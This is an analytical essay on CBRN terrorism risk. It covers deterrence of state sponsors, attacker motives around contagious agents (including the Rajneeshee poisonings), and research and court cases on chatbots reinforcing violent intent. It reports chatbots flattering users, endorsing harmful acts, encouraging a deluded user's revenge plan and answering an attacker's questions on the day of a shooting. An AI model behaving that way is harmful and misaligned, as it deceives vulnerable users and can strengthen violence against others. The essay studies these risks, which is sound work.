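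The figures measure how often investigators identify the group behind an attack, not the state that sponsored it. Lieber and Press rely on the small number of suspects to link the group to a state. Most groups with state support have only one or two sponsors, and in 2013 Pakistan was the only sponsor of terrorism with nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. The United States named North Korea a state sponsor of terrorism again in 2017, which still leaves only two suspects.

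Lieber and Press also argue that attribution depends less on analysing the bomb's material than on intercepted calls, informants, routine police work and tips from allies. This strengthens their case, because a sponsor could not protect itself just by disguising where the material came from. The argument that states would not deliberately give nuclear weapons to proxies is very strong. It would hold even if attribution succeeded much less often, since few leaders would risk their country's destruction if the chance of discovery were even one in three.

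### Why biological weapons are a harder case

A nuclear explosion is unmistakably an attack, and only a few countries can supply the nuclear material. A disease outbreak may be natural or accidental, so investigators might first have to establish that it was an attack. They would also start with a much longer list of suspects, because many dangerous microbes exist in the wild and in laboratories around the world.

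A higher death toll may not make attribution more likely for disease either. Manheim and Lewis class the influenza epidemic of 1977 and 1978, which infected millions of people, as an accident, but describe the type of programme behind it as "unclear". They class an anthrax outbreak in Rhodesia in the late 1970s, which infected thousands of people and killed at least 82, as intentional, though other researchers dispute this. Decades of study have not settled who was responsible for either outbreak. Manheim and Lewis think it nearly certain that some events involving biological weapons will never become public, because governments have strong reasons to hide them.

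The FBI took seven years to trace the 2001 anthrax letters to a suspect, even though they were clearly an attack. Still, informants and intercepted messages can expose those behind an attack whatever the weapon, so a sponsor of biological terrorism could not count on staying anonymous.

Whether that uncertainty would tempt a sponsor depends on the size of the punishment as well as the chance of receiving it. If loss of control is left aside, a transfer is attractive only when:

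gain from the attack > chance of being identified × loss from retaliation

Suppose a leader values a successful attack at 5 and the survival of the government at 100. If the chance of identification is 97 percent, the expected loss is 97. If the chance is 20 percent, the expected loss is 20, which is still four times the gain. The transfer would be worthwhile only if the chance were below 5 percent.

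This calculation assumes that the victim would punish a suspect as severely as a proven culprit. Lieber and Press make that assumption for a nuclear attack, and ask whether lingering doubts would stop Israel's leaders from striking Iran if Hezbollah, Iran's closest ally in Lebanon, had set off a nuclear bomb. Restraint seems much more likely after an outbreak that might have been natural. If the victim imposed only sanctions, which the leader counts as a loss of 10, the expected loss at a 20 percent chance of identification would be 2, less than the gain. So nuclear deterrence carries over to biological weapons only if victims are willing to retaliate heavily on incomplete evidence.

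Loss of control is at least as serious a problem with biological weapons as with nuclear ones, because a proxy that received a live culture might be able to grow more of it, while it could use a bomb only once.

### Transfers that no leader chooses

Deterrence works on a government that controls its weapons. *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, August 2013) responded to Lieber and Press by stressing that nuclear terrorism remains a danger even if no state deliberately hands over a weapon.

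A collapsing government can leave chemical weapons behind, as Assad's did in Syria. Syria declared its chemical weapons in 2013, and by 2016 inspectors thought they had overseen the end of the programme. After Assad fell, the new government promised to cooperate. Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026) reports that Syria had declared 26 sites, but that inspectors had information about more than 100 others. In May 2026, according to Space War, inspectors reported finding dozens of undeclared munitions, including bombs and rockets, at several of the suspected sites.

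Nobody has shown that any of these weapons reached a terrorist group. It is still worrying that they lay outside international supervision through years of civil war, in a country where the Islamic State had already used chemical weapons. Koblentz (2026) reports in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has stopped funding the work of finding and destroying chemical weapons, which puts that work at risk.

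An official could also sell or give away what the government wants to keep. Leah objects that Lieber and Press assume nuclear material would come from a state, when it might come from an individual such as A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad. Khan's known customers were governments, which could sustain years of industrial work. His case is therefore better evidence that insiders will sell nuclear technology than that terrorists could use it.

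A reader of Lieber and Press's article suggested that a state might order an attack and then blame a rogue branch of its security services. Press replied that if an adviser proposed this to Iran's supreme leader, he predicted the adviser would be hanged. This is a convincing reason to doubt that a leader would use an invented rogue officer as an excuse, but it does not apply to an officer who really acts without orders. Press accepted that a rogue commander could get a bomb if a government collapsed.

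Weapons could also be stolen without any decision by the leadership. Ivins had access to the spores because of his job, and a guard or technician at a state weapons site might have similar access. Someone who stole a finished munition would avoid most of the scientific work but would still need skill to move and use it.

The threat of retaliation also deters a government less when it expects to fall anyway. Lieber and Press would answer that such a government could attack directly, but it may no longer have working missiles or aircraft, and its allies abroad might be its only remaining means of attack. Air strikes on a suspected weapons programme are therefore risky. They may destroy the weapons, but if they also convince the leadership that it will fall, they remove its main reason for restraint. Even this does not make a transfer likely, because a defeated leader may still hope for exile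 or want to protect family members.

### Skills that leave a war zone

A state can share knowledge without supplying a weapon, and fighters can pass knowledge on without any state deciding to share it. Al-Qaeda sought expertise this way when it met with the Pakistani nuclear scientist Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood. Kempkey and colleagues argue that wars give people practical experience of making a technology work under real conditions, which an AI model cannot easily provide.

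Their main example is drones. Mexican drug cartels carried out five drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. People linked to cartels have reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones. But the legion did not exist until 2022, so it cannot explain the jump from 2020 to 2021, and the cartels evidently learned a good deal without it.

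Kempkey and colleagues judge that skills from war zones are unlikely to increase the number of attempts at catastrophic terrorism. They think it "likely or probable" (roughly 55 to 75 percent on the British intelligence scale they use) that these skills will raise the success rate in the near term, and highly likely that they will do so as AI advances. They consider an increase in the severity of attacks a realistic possibility. They are "moderately confident" in this assessment because the spread of skills is documented, but the spread of advanced AI is harder to predict.

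The distinction between attempts and success makes sense, since a veteran gains competence from a war but not necessarily a wish to kill civilians. But drones are a favourable example, because anyone can buy one, practise in a field and see at once whether it works. None of this is true of biological work, and few soldiers in any current war are learning it.

### What AI changes

A sponsor usually gives its proxy weapons, money, training and a safe place to operate. AI could replace part of the training. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that it might also shorten the decades of cooperation that proxy networks have needed, but they are least confident in this idea because it has no precedent.

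If a proxy needs less training from its sponsor, the sponsor has less power to restrain it. A government that supplies everything can prevent an attack that would bring retaliation on itself by refusing to help, but refusing may not stop a group that has already worked out how to proceed with the help of a chatbot. The government might still be punished, since the victim may not believe that the group acted alone. Sponsors therefore have a reason to watch their proxies more closely and perhaps to warn them against such attacks.

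AI could also make it harder to trace an attack to a state sponsor. Lieber and Press's method of identifying the sponsor from the group depends on the group being unable to make the weapon itself. Groups will remain unable to make nuclear weapons for as long as states control the material. For biological weapons, AI could make it more plausible that a group had acted without a state's help, so a guilty sponsor could deny its role more convincingly. The effect would be small at first, because the equipment and practised technique involved would still suggest outside help.

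The larger effect may be on governments themselves. A state programme has most of what a lone novice lacks, including secure buildings, salaried staff, legal ways to buy equipment and years to work through failures. A poor country may have all of these but too few specialists, and AI is best suited to filling that gap. A rich country with hundreds of experienced scientists would gain less from AI advice, although it could make better use of the most advanced tools.

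Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had tested the model extensively, and warned that ruling out the next level of capability might soon be "difficult or impossible". Its statement was about the limits of testing. It did not show that the model could provide such help, and Anthropic did not say that any government had received it. But developers have released more capable models since then, and testing a model's value to a state is harder than testing its value to a novice, because a company cannot easily recruit a weapons programme for a trial as it can recruit students.

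Company safeguards also matter less against governments, which can run open-weight models on their own computers. Zhang cites an estimate that these models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. The State Department judges that China is probably capable of using publicly available AI tools in work related to biological weapons, but the same must be true of most countries with a university. It also judges that China probably cannot make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation. If so, poorer states must have even more difficulty making it, and advice from a model will not remove that difficulty.

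Most governments are not kept from making biological weapons by a lack of skill. The Biological Weapons Convention had 186 members at the end of 2024, many of them with excellent laboratories, and the State Department accuses only two of running an offensive programme today. AI therefore matters most for the few governments that want such weapons and lack the experts to make them. A new programme in one of those countries would also train more scientists who might sell their knowledge, and produce more stocks that someone could steal if the government fell.

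## Why an attacker would or would not want a contagious agent

A weapon that isn't contagious harms only the people exposed at the place of release, so the number of victims depends on how much the attacker releases and how many people are nearby. If the weapon causes a contagious disease, the number also depends on how many others each sick person infects. If an attacker infected 100 people and each sick person infected two more on average, the tenth round of infection alone would produce about 100,000 new cases, unless people changed their behaviour or became immune. If every two sick people infected only one more between them, the outbreak would die out after about 200 cases.

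Japan's biological attacks on Chinese towns during the Second World War suggest how many more people an attack can kill if the disease spreads. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite records in which the attacks caused an average of 330 casualties each, but one led to a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people.

An attacker who starts an epidemic cannot choose who catches the disease or when it stops. For most attackers this is a serious drawback.

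### What each actor stands to lose

For decades, many experts thought that terrorists wanted to control events and would therefore avoid chemical and biological weapons. Hoffman (2000), in *New and Continuing Forms of Terrorism*, quotes an unnamed expert from the 1980s who said that terrorists, like war planners, "believe they can control what they start". A weapon that they could not aim might kill their ethnic kin, their fellow believers or the people they claimed to represent. Brian Jenkins had made a related point in 1975, that terrorists could not undo radioactive contamination even after achieving their political goals. The objection applies more strongly to a contagious disease, because disease spreads while contamination stays roughly where it is.

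Stern (1996), in *Weapons of Mass Impact*, considers contagious agents probably less attractive to terrorists, partly because even attackers who wanted to limit casualties might be unable to do so. Stern also observes that the Irish Republican Army would have raised much less money in Boston if it had used plague. Donors might object to plague wherever the group used it, and they would also have to worry about catching it. Al-Qaeda has sympathizers in so many countries that it could hardly start an epidemic anywhere without endangering some of them.

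A government has troops, a population and allies to protect. Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023), in *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, argue that a global biological catastrophe would not serve the political, economic and military aims that states generally have. They are less confident that states will avoid biological weapons altogether. A government might believe it could carry out a targeted attack without harming its own people, but the disease could then spread much further than it intended.

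Deterrence is a possible exception, because a government might want its enemies to fear a disease that nobody could stop. Millett and Snyder-Beattie know of no state programme that tried to build a weapon capable of causing extinction, but they think the logic of mutually assured destruction could give a state a reason to try. Such a threat is hard to believe because carrying it out would also kill the country's own people, but the same is largely true of nuclear war, and governments still rely on nuclear threats.

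An extortionist who released a contagious agent could no longer offer to withhold the attack in exchange for money, because nobody can call back a contagious disease once it is spreading. Threatening to start an epidemic might still frighten a victim into paying, but the extortionist has no financial reason to carry out the threat.

An attacker who wants to kill everyone would want an agent that spreads, because no attacker could reach all of humanity with a contained weapon. The loss of control that would ruin an extortionist's plan would therefore not deter this attacker.

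### The Rajneeshee poisonings

In 1981 followers of the Indian spiritual leader Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh began building a commune on a ranch in Oregon. After years of conflict with their neighbours over land and local government, they decided to take control of Wasco County by winning two of the three seats on its governing board in November 1984. To gain votes, they brought in thousands of homeless people from across the United States. According to Turner and colleagues, they would still have had only about 5,500 votes against 14,000 if everyone had voted. To win, the cult would have had to keep more than 8,500 of its opponents, or about 61 percent, at home.

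Rajneesh's secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, suggested making local voters ill. She gave the task to Ma Anand Puja, a nurse who ran the commune's medical corporation. In September 1984, as a test, members contaminated food in restaurants in The Dalles, the town with the most voters in the area. The poisonings made 751 people ill but killed nobody. The New Republic's *Bhagwan's Biggest Gamble* reports that about 45 people went to hospital. Pacific University's *Takeovers, Poisonings and the 1984 Election* explains that the plotters hoped residents would be too sick to vote on election day.

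The 751 victims equaled only about 5 percent of the number of opposing voters, so an election-day attack of that size would probably not have changed the result. The plotters needed far more people to fall ill, though they did not need anyone to die. A contagious disease might have reached more voters, but it could also have spread to the commune, where thousands of people lived close together and had to be well enough to vote.

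Turner and colleagues report that Puja considered more harmful options, including diseases that spread from person to person, before choosing a bacterium that usually causes a milder illness. The election is a good explanation for her choice, though this is an inference from the plan. Moral scruples are a much less likely explanation. Sheela told an assistant that one enlightened master was worth more than a thousand unenlightened people, and Puja had already nearly killed Rajneesh's personal doctor in a dispute within the commune.

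McCormack's *Apocalypse Here* dates Puja's orders for the more dangerous organisms to 25 September 1984, more than two weeks after the first restaurant customers fell ill. If the date is right, the timing also suggests that the plotters had not ruled out deadlier weapons even after the milder one had worked.

It was partly luck that nobody died. A county official whom the group poisoned in an earlier test spent four days in hospital and was reportedly close to death. A pregnant woman who fell ill in The Dalles barely survived, as did her baby. Even attackers who want to make people only temporarily ill may cause worse harm than they intend.

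The plan failed before election day. On 10 October the county clerk stopped registering voters because of probable fraud, and the cult's only declared candidate later withdrew. The New Republic reports that only 249 residents of the commune voted. Making more voters ill would have achieved nothing without a realistic chance of winning, and Turner and colleagues give the failure of the registration scheme as one reason the group lost interest in further mass poisonings. They also cite closer attention from health officials and the difficulty of repeating the attack.

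Some members nevertheless went on planning violence. McCormack, a journalist who had investigated the cult for *Oregon Magazine*, describes a later plot to kill people on a list of enemies, including the US attorney for Oregon. McCormack also quotes Judith Miller's book *Germs*, which reports that Puja repeatedly tried to grow a transmissible virus as a weapon, apparently without success. Rajneesh had predicted that this virus would kill two-thirds of the world's population, but Miller writes that Puja saw it as "a means of control and intimidation". Intimidation only works on living people, so her attempts are weak evidence that she wanted to fulfil the prophecy. If the account is accurate, though, the virus's ability to spread did not deter her.

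Miller relied heavily on statements that the commune's former mayor and a laboratory assistant gave to the authorities. The mayor had taken part in the poisonings, so he had a reason to emphasize what Puja and Sheela had done. Even so, the case is a reason not to classify a group permanently by its first attack. The election explains why the Rajneeshees wanted a limited illness in 1984, but an analyst could not have predicted Puja's later work from it.

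### When the risk to oneself does not deter

The argument that attackers will avoid contagious agents for fear of harming themselves or their own people assumes that the attackers understand how far the disease could spread, care about the people it would reach, and do not expect themselves or their followers to be protected.

An attacker who believes God decides who falls ill, and trusts in his protection, may accept everything scientists say about a disease and still not expect it to follow the usual pattern. Ignorance or overconfidence can also lead an attacker with no religious beliefs to misjudge how a disease will spread. Whoever sent the anthrax letters in 2001 may not have foreseen whom the letters would kill, even though anthrax does not normally spread between people, and the course of an epidemic would be much harder to predict.

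Yassif and colleagues suggest that the damage done by the COVID-19 pandemic could make biological weapons more attractive to attackers. But billions of people also learned from the pandemic that a contagious disease spreads across borders, which should discourage an attacker who has family or supporters to lose.

An attacker who is willing to die may still refuse to use a contagious agent, because the disease could also kill the group the attacker is dying for, including the attacker's own parents and children. People often assume that willingness to die is enough to remove the fear of contagion. *Overstatements and Understatements in the Debate on Synthetic Biology, Bioterrorism and Ethics* argues that the risk of catching the disease may not discourage terrorists, since some will sacrifice themselves to harm others. This is true of the risk to the attacker's own life, but it doesn't address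 the risk to the attacker's family and group.

The belief that only a chosen remnant matters goes further, because it removes concern for almost everyone else. Stern lists several kinds of groups likely to ignore the usual moral and political limits, including those driven by extreme racial hatred, those that reject conventional morality for religious reasons, and those that feel superior to society. The list helps identify groups that might kill a great many people, but fewer of them would want a contagious agent. A white supremacist may feel no guilt about killing people of other races and still want white people to survive. Religious extremists may despise unbelievers but have fellow believers in every large city.

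Attackers who expect to be protected may reject the third assumption. They might believe that they have a treatment, that they can wait somewhere safe, or that their own people are naturally more resistant. Critch and Tsimerman describe a fictional robotics company that releases a deadly disease after developing a vaccine for its employees. The company also hopes to use the vaccine to bargain for its safety, which gives it another reason to attack. The bargaining fails and most of humanity dies. The story illustrates how a group with an ordinary motive, self-preservation, could come to accept an epidemic, though it is not evidence that anyone would.

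An attacker who believes a vaccine will protect their own group may be just as willing to release a contagious agent whether or not the vaccine works. The leaders of R.I.S.E. and Aum Shinrikyo wanted their groups to survive, but they thought those groups could escape what happened to everyone else.

Past attacks provide only limited evidence about how much the fear of contagion matters. The recent biological attacks in START's database all involved toxins, and none of the agents Aum is known to have released was contagious in the ordinary sense. The attackers may have wanted to avoid an uncontrolled epidemic, but they may equally have used whatever they could obtain. Hoffman adds that even the religious groups that worried analysts in the 1990s generally kept to guns and bombs, so an attacker may forgo contagious weapons without thinking about contagion at all.

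### How a small group can dominate the risk

If most political attackers avoid contagion, attacks by them may tell us little about the worst possible attack. Millett and Snyder-Beattie nevertheless try to estimate the risk of extinction by extending the pattern of past attacks. They use a power law, a mathematical relationship in which the number of attacks falls by a fixed proportion each time the death toll rises by a fixed multiple. Their estimate for chemical and biological terrorism is:

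Chance that an attack kills at least *x* people = *x*<sup>−0.5</sup>

Under this formula, an attack that kills at least ten times as many people is only about a third as likely. Each tenfold range of death tolls therefore adds more to the expected number of deaths than the range below it. If the formula held for attacks that killed up to 5 billion people, more than 98 percent of the expected deaths would come from attacks that killed over a million.

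The formula gives a chance of about 14 in a million that an attack will kill more than 5 billion people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume one attack a year and a 10 percent chance that such a disaster would lead to extinction, which gives an annual extinction risk of about 1.4 in a million. They call the method naive and warn that their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

Their rate of one attack a year is probably too high for the formula, which assumes that every attack kills at least one person. The rate includes hoaxes, threats and attacks that hurt nobody. They cite a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the anthrax letters killed anyone. Using a rate of one fatal attack over that period would reduce the estimate roughly fortyfold.

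Extending the same curve from small attacks to enormous ones is also a problem. Blackmailers who poison food have different aims from groups that want to end humanity, so the number of blackmailers is a poor guide to how many such groups exist. A weapon that isn't contagious can also harm only the people the attacker can reach. The curve could therefore fall much faster beyond a certain death toll, unless some attackers wanted contagion or caused it by mistake.

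Treating the two groups separately makes the uncertainty clearer. Suppose 1,000 attackers with limited aims kill an average of two people each, or 2,000 in total, and one other attacker, who wants a disease to spread, has a one in a thousand chance of killing 10 million people. That one attacker adds 10,000 expected deaths, five times as many as the others combined. If there were ten such attackers instead of one, the total would rise from 12,000 to 102,000, while doubling the number of attackers with limited aims would add only 2,000. These figures are invented, but they show why an accurate count of attackers with limited aims would not be enough to estimate the total risk.

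Nobody has a good count of the attackers who would want an epidemic. Yassif and colleagues quote the biosecurity expert Lawrence Kerr, who said there were once 3,000 named apocalyptic groups around the world, and they think it fair to assume that some would readily cause a global catastrophe. But most apocalyptic believers are passive, so this is not a count of potential attackers. If one group in a hundred would act, there would be 30 such groups, but if only one in ten thousand would, there would probably be none. The count also omits lone individuals, as well as governments and political attackers who might start an epidemic because they thought they could contain it.

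## Whether chatbots push people toward violence

People tell chatbots about their loneliness, anger and political beliefs, and the replies might change what they want. Debate about AI and weapons mostly concerns whether AI makes attackers more capable. But if most of the risk comes from a few people who would welcome an epidemic, a technology that slightly increased their number could matter more than one that made many ordinary attackers better at chemistry.

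AI could strengthen a person's intent to commit violence in at least four ways. A chatbot might agree with a user's grievance, or take the place of friends who would have objected. Propagandists might use AI to write a different appeal for each reader. AI itself might also anger people who lose jobs to it or fear that it will destroy humanity.

| Way AI might raise intent | What would show that AI was the cause | What could look the same |
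|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a grievance | People randomly given an agreeable chatbot become and stay more hostile than people given one that disagrees | Angry users steer the chatbot into agreeing |
| Replacing human company | Users lose touch with friends after they start using a companion app, and similar non-users do not | Lonely people seek out companion apps |
| Tailored propaganda | Readers of personalized messages join violent groups more often than readers of standard ones | Extremists publish more but persuade nobody new |
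| New grievances | Violence rises among people AI has harmed, compared with similar people it has not | People who were already violent choose AI as their target |

Researchers cannot ethically run an experiment to test whether a chatbot makes someone kill. They can measure beliefs and intentions in volunteers, but for actual violence they have to rely on individual cases and statistics.

### Agreement and delusion

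Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. The paper also reports three experiments with 2,405 people.

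A 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues describes two of these experiments. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who got a non-sycophantic one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other, 804 people only read about a conflict and imagined being part of it. The effects there were larger, at roughly 2 points and 1.5 points.

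The experiments leave little doubt that agreement makes people surer of themselves, but becoming less willing to apologize is a much smaller change than becoming willing to kill. Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose fairly minor conflicts and asked about intentions straight after the conversation. They also compared one chatbot with another, not with the people a user would otherwise have talked to, who for an angry teenager might be a sensible friend or members of a network like 764.

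People who are already losing touch with reality may be more vulnerable. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or others linked to a chatbot. Users expressed violent thoughts about others in 82 confirmed messages. The chatbots discouraged violence in only about 17 percent of these cases. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged it, a third and 17 percent, so the true share is unclear.

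In one conversation, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and told him that if he still wanted revenge, he should take it with her beside him. This reads as encouragement. Moore and colleagues kept only logs with signs of delusion and had no comparison group, so their figures don't measure how often chatbots cause delusions or violence. About four in five of the chats were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and newer models may respond differently.

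Chatbots can also weaken dangerous beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in 2024 that dialogue with an AI model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. If a model can talk someone out of a false belief, it can presumably strengthen one too, so its effect depends heavily on whether it argues with users or agrees with them. In ordinary use, chatbots may be more likely to agree. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated sycophantic answers about 9 percent higher in quality and were more willing to use that chatbot again, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep the flattery.

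### The man who went to Windsor Castle

On Christmas Day 2021, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail entered the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer he was there to kill the Queen. According to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, a companion he had created on the app Replika. When he told Sarai he was an assassin, it continued to express love for him.

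The order of events makes it very unlikely that Chail got the idea from Sarai. In *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023), the judge found that Chail had conceived of the killing earlier in 2021, before he became psychotic. That spring he applied for military and police jobs, partly to get closer to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December.

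The chatbot, Sarai, may still have strengthened Chail's resolve. A psychiatrist who treated him thought his loneliness and depression had made him particularly vulnerable to its apparent encouragement. The prosecution's psychiatrist disagreed about much else but also thought the chatbot's supportive replies might have reinforced his intentions. Three days before the attack, Chail asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and Sarai replied that it would be all right. He also expected to be united with Sarai after death, and described this as quite a big motivation.

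But Sarai may also have helped to stop Chail. Earlier that month, it had told him that his purpose was to live. Chail said to police that he remembered this while hiding in the grounds and decided to give himself up. The judge accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan.

Without the app, Chail would probably still have had the plan and the weapon. He would also have had some encouragement from the imaginary figures he had long experienced, who he said told him he was on the right path. Nobody can know whether he would have reached the castle, or whether he would have surrendered there. The case supports the idea that a chatbot can affect a person who has already decided to kill, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot made him more or less likely to kill overall.

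### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Fortune (2026) reports that he wounded six others, though some local reports say five. Prosecutors have charged Phoenix Ikner, then a 20-year-old student there. PBS reports that he has pleaded not guilty. *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (Chaney, 2026) reports that his trial will not begin until June 2027, so no court has yet tested the evidence.

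Prosecutors released more than 13,000 messages between Ikner and ChatGPT. Orlando Weekly reports that he had expressed suicidal thoughts since March 2024, blamed society for being against him, and asked nearly a year before the shooting whether the Oklahoma City bomber had been right. ChatGPT suggested a counsellor and a crisis line, according to WKMG's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026). But on the morning of the attack, it answered his questions about how the country would react to a shooting at the university, how many victims it took to attract national coverage, and how guns worked.

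He had been asking about terrorism and earlier school shootings for weeks, so he was probably already considering an attack when he asked about the country's reaction. WKMG writes that this question appears to have set off the plan, which seems unlikely because he asked it only about two hours before the shooting. Neither news outlet quotes a message in which ChatGPT proposed violence.

If ChatGPT influenced Ikner's motive, it most likely did so through its answers about publicity. If he wanted fame, confirmation that he would get it might have made him more determined. But anyone who follows the news knows that a university shooting attracts national coverage, and he could have found the same information with a search engine. His despair and his interest in mass killers would probably have existed without ChatGPT. It is much less certain that he would still have attacked that day, because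 a person who had followed the whole conversation might have recognized the danger and intervened.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office explains in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* that under Florida law, anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime may be as responsible as the person who commits it. The state also sued OpenAI on 1 June, according to WFSU's *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026). Kveglis (2026) reports in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* that in September Uthmeier asked a judge to halt work on new models until OpenAI adds more safety measures.

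OpenAI is also asking a federal court to dismiss a lawsuit over the shooting. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

None of these cases is likely to establish whether ChatGPT changed Ikner's mind. Someone can be guilty of aiding a killer who had already made up his mind, so a conviction would not show that the chatbot persuaded Ikner. An acquittal would not rule out persuasion, since a court might decide that the company could not have foreseen the attack.

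Ikner's messages do suggest a weakness in how companies test chatbots. A question about a gun's safety catch is usually harmless, but it is alarming from a suicidal person who has just asked about school shootings. ISD's *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026) recommends that companies test longer, escalating conversations and find ways to intervene beyond refusing to answer or closing the account.

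### Propaganda and new grievances

Extremists already use AI to produce propaganda. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), by three researchers at the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), describes this use as widespread among jihadists and far-right accelerationists. This is evidence that AI makes propaganda easier to produce, but the propaganda may only reach people who already agree with it. Broekaret and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, warn against assuming that a new technology will cause mass radicalization just because terrorists have adopted it.

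ICCT also cites a July 2026 analysis from the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) that treats AI as an environment in which people may become radicalized. In ICCT's summary of this and similar research, chatbots have features "designed to reinforce radicalisation processes, rather than reducing them". "Designed" is too strong, because a chatbot could reinforce extremist views without anyone intending it if users prefer agreement and companies train models on what users prefer. An undated article for GNET questions the evidence behind a widely reported warning that chatbots could radicalize people.

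AI could also anger people who never talk to a chatbot. According to ICCT, an analysis from the Combating Terrorism Center considers whether job losses and social isolation caused by AI might produce new grievances, and whether data centres and the heads of AI companies might become targets. To attribute a dismissed worker's attack on a data centre to AI, investigators would need to establish that he lost his job because of AI and had not been planning violence for another reason. Even then, if AI had not existed, he might have attacked a different employer, in which case AI would have changed the target but not the number of attackers.

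People who attack AI companies because they fear human extinction would have little reason to seek a CBRN weapon. They want humanity to survive, and their opponents work in known buildings. A person who wants to bring down industrial society, as Ted Kaczynski did, might cite AI as one more justification and care less about killing bystanders.

### What a billion users implies

More than a billion people use AI, or roughly one in eight worldwide. If attackers used it at the same rate as everyone else, about 12 of every 100 would be users even if chatbots had no effect on violence. The share would be much higher among young attackers in rich countries. Moore and colleagues cite a survey in which 52 percent of American teenagers said they regularly used AI for companionship. At that rate, about half of teenage attackers in the United States would have had an AI companion by coincidence.

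ICCT has identified at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. That rate, about one every two months, would not be surprising even if AI had no influence on motive. Ikner asked ChatGPT about homework, haircuts and weight loss almost daily. Someone who consults a chatbot about everything is likely to ask it about an attack they are planning too.

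A better test would compare attackers with similar people who have not attacked anyone. Suppose that 60 of 100 attackers had confided in a chatbot, compared with 500 of 1,000 people of the same age, sex, country and mental health. The odds of having confided in one would be 1.5 times as high for the attackers. But with samples this small, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.0 to 2.3, so the difference could be due to chance. If a larger study confirmed the difference, it might be because people who are already violent prefer a listener who does not object.

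The number of users also makes it difficult to rule out a small effect. If chatbots turned one user in 100 million into an attacker each year, a billion users would produce ten more attackers a year. An experiment with a few thousand volunteers could not detect this effect. If the world averaged 100 such attackers a year, annual statistics could not detect it either, because the total would normally vary by about ten from year to year.

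Court records are also one-sided, because they include people who attacked after talking to a chatbot but not those whom a chatbot calmed down or persuaded to see a counsellor. Chatbot companies could look for both groups in their own data, though they would have to infer what each user went on to do.

### From violence to a CBRN weapon

Even if chatbots do make some people violent, few of those people would seek a CBRN weapon. Take the ten additional attackers a year from the example above, and the earlier illustrative assumptions that 5 percent of attackers could persist in a long technical project and that 10 percent of those would give up their usual weapon:

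10 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.05 candidates a year

At that rate, one person every 20 years would make a serious start, and most of those people would fail. The cases so far fit this pattern. Chail looked for a firearm before he bought a crossbow, and the Florida State gunman used a shotgun and a pistol. The Decoder quotes Juelich's conclusion that Boko Haram's use of AI "remains conventional". Some former members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, but this does not show that AI gave it the idea.

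The type of grievance a chatbot reinforces also matters. A chatbot that agrees with a user about a cruel boss or a former girlfriend reinforces anger at only one person. To make a user want an epidemic, it would have to strengthen a much broader belief, for example that humanity deserves to die or that the user has a mission to remake the world.

Moore and colleagues did find chatbots encouraging beliefs of this kind. More than a third of the chatbots' messages attributed great importance to users or their ideas. One user tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet. Nothing in the summary of the case suggests that the user wanted to hurt anyone. But Aum's founder also believed he had a mission to save the world, and his followers' admiration protected him from criticism. A chatbot could offer similar admiration to someone with no followers.

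Constant encouragement might help such a person persist through months of failure, which would raise the number of serious attempts. If 20 percent rather than 5 percent of the ten additional attackers could persist, there would be one candidate every five years. The same flattery could also make those attempts more likely to fail. Nine of the 19 users in the study by Moore and colleagues had developed pseudoscientific theories, for example about faster-than-light travel, in conversations full of praise. Aum's scientists exaggerated their progress to please their leader, and a sycophantic chatbot might similarly assure a novice that a failed experiment had worked.

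## Whether AI adds new attackers or helps capable ones

Most people who want to kill strangers would need a lot of help to make a CBRN weapon, while a few specialists would need only a little. AI could increase the danger by making some novices capable, or by improving the chances of any specialist who decided to attack. If novices gain most, an AI company can reduce the risk by refusing dangerous questions from the general public, but if specialists gain most, it has to decide which scientists to trust.

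### Two views of who gains

Holden Karnofsky thinks AI could give people who want to carry out a biological attack the skills they lack. According to *Dark Speculation*, few people both want a biological weapon and know how to make one. Karnofsky compares a sufficiently capable model to an expert adviser whom any terrorist could consult.

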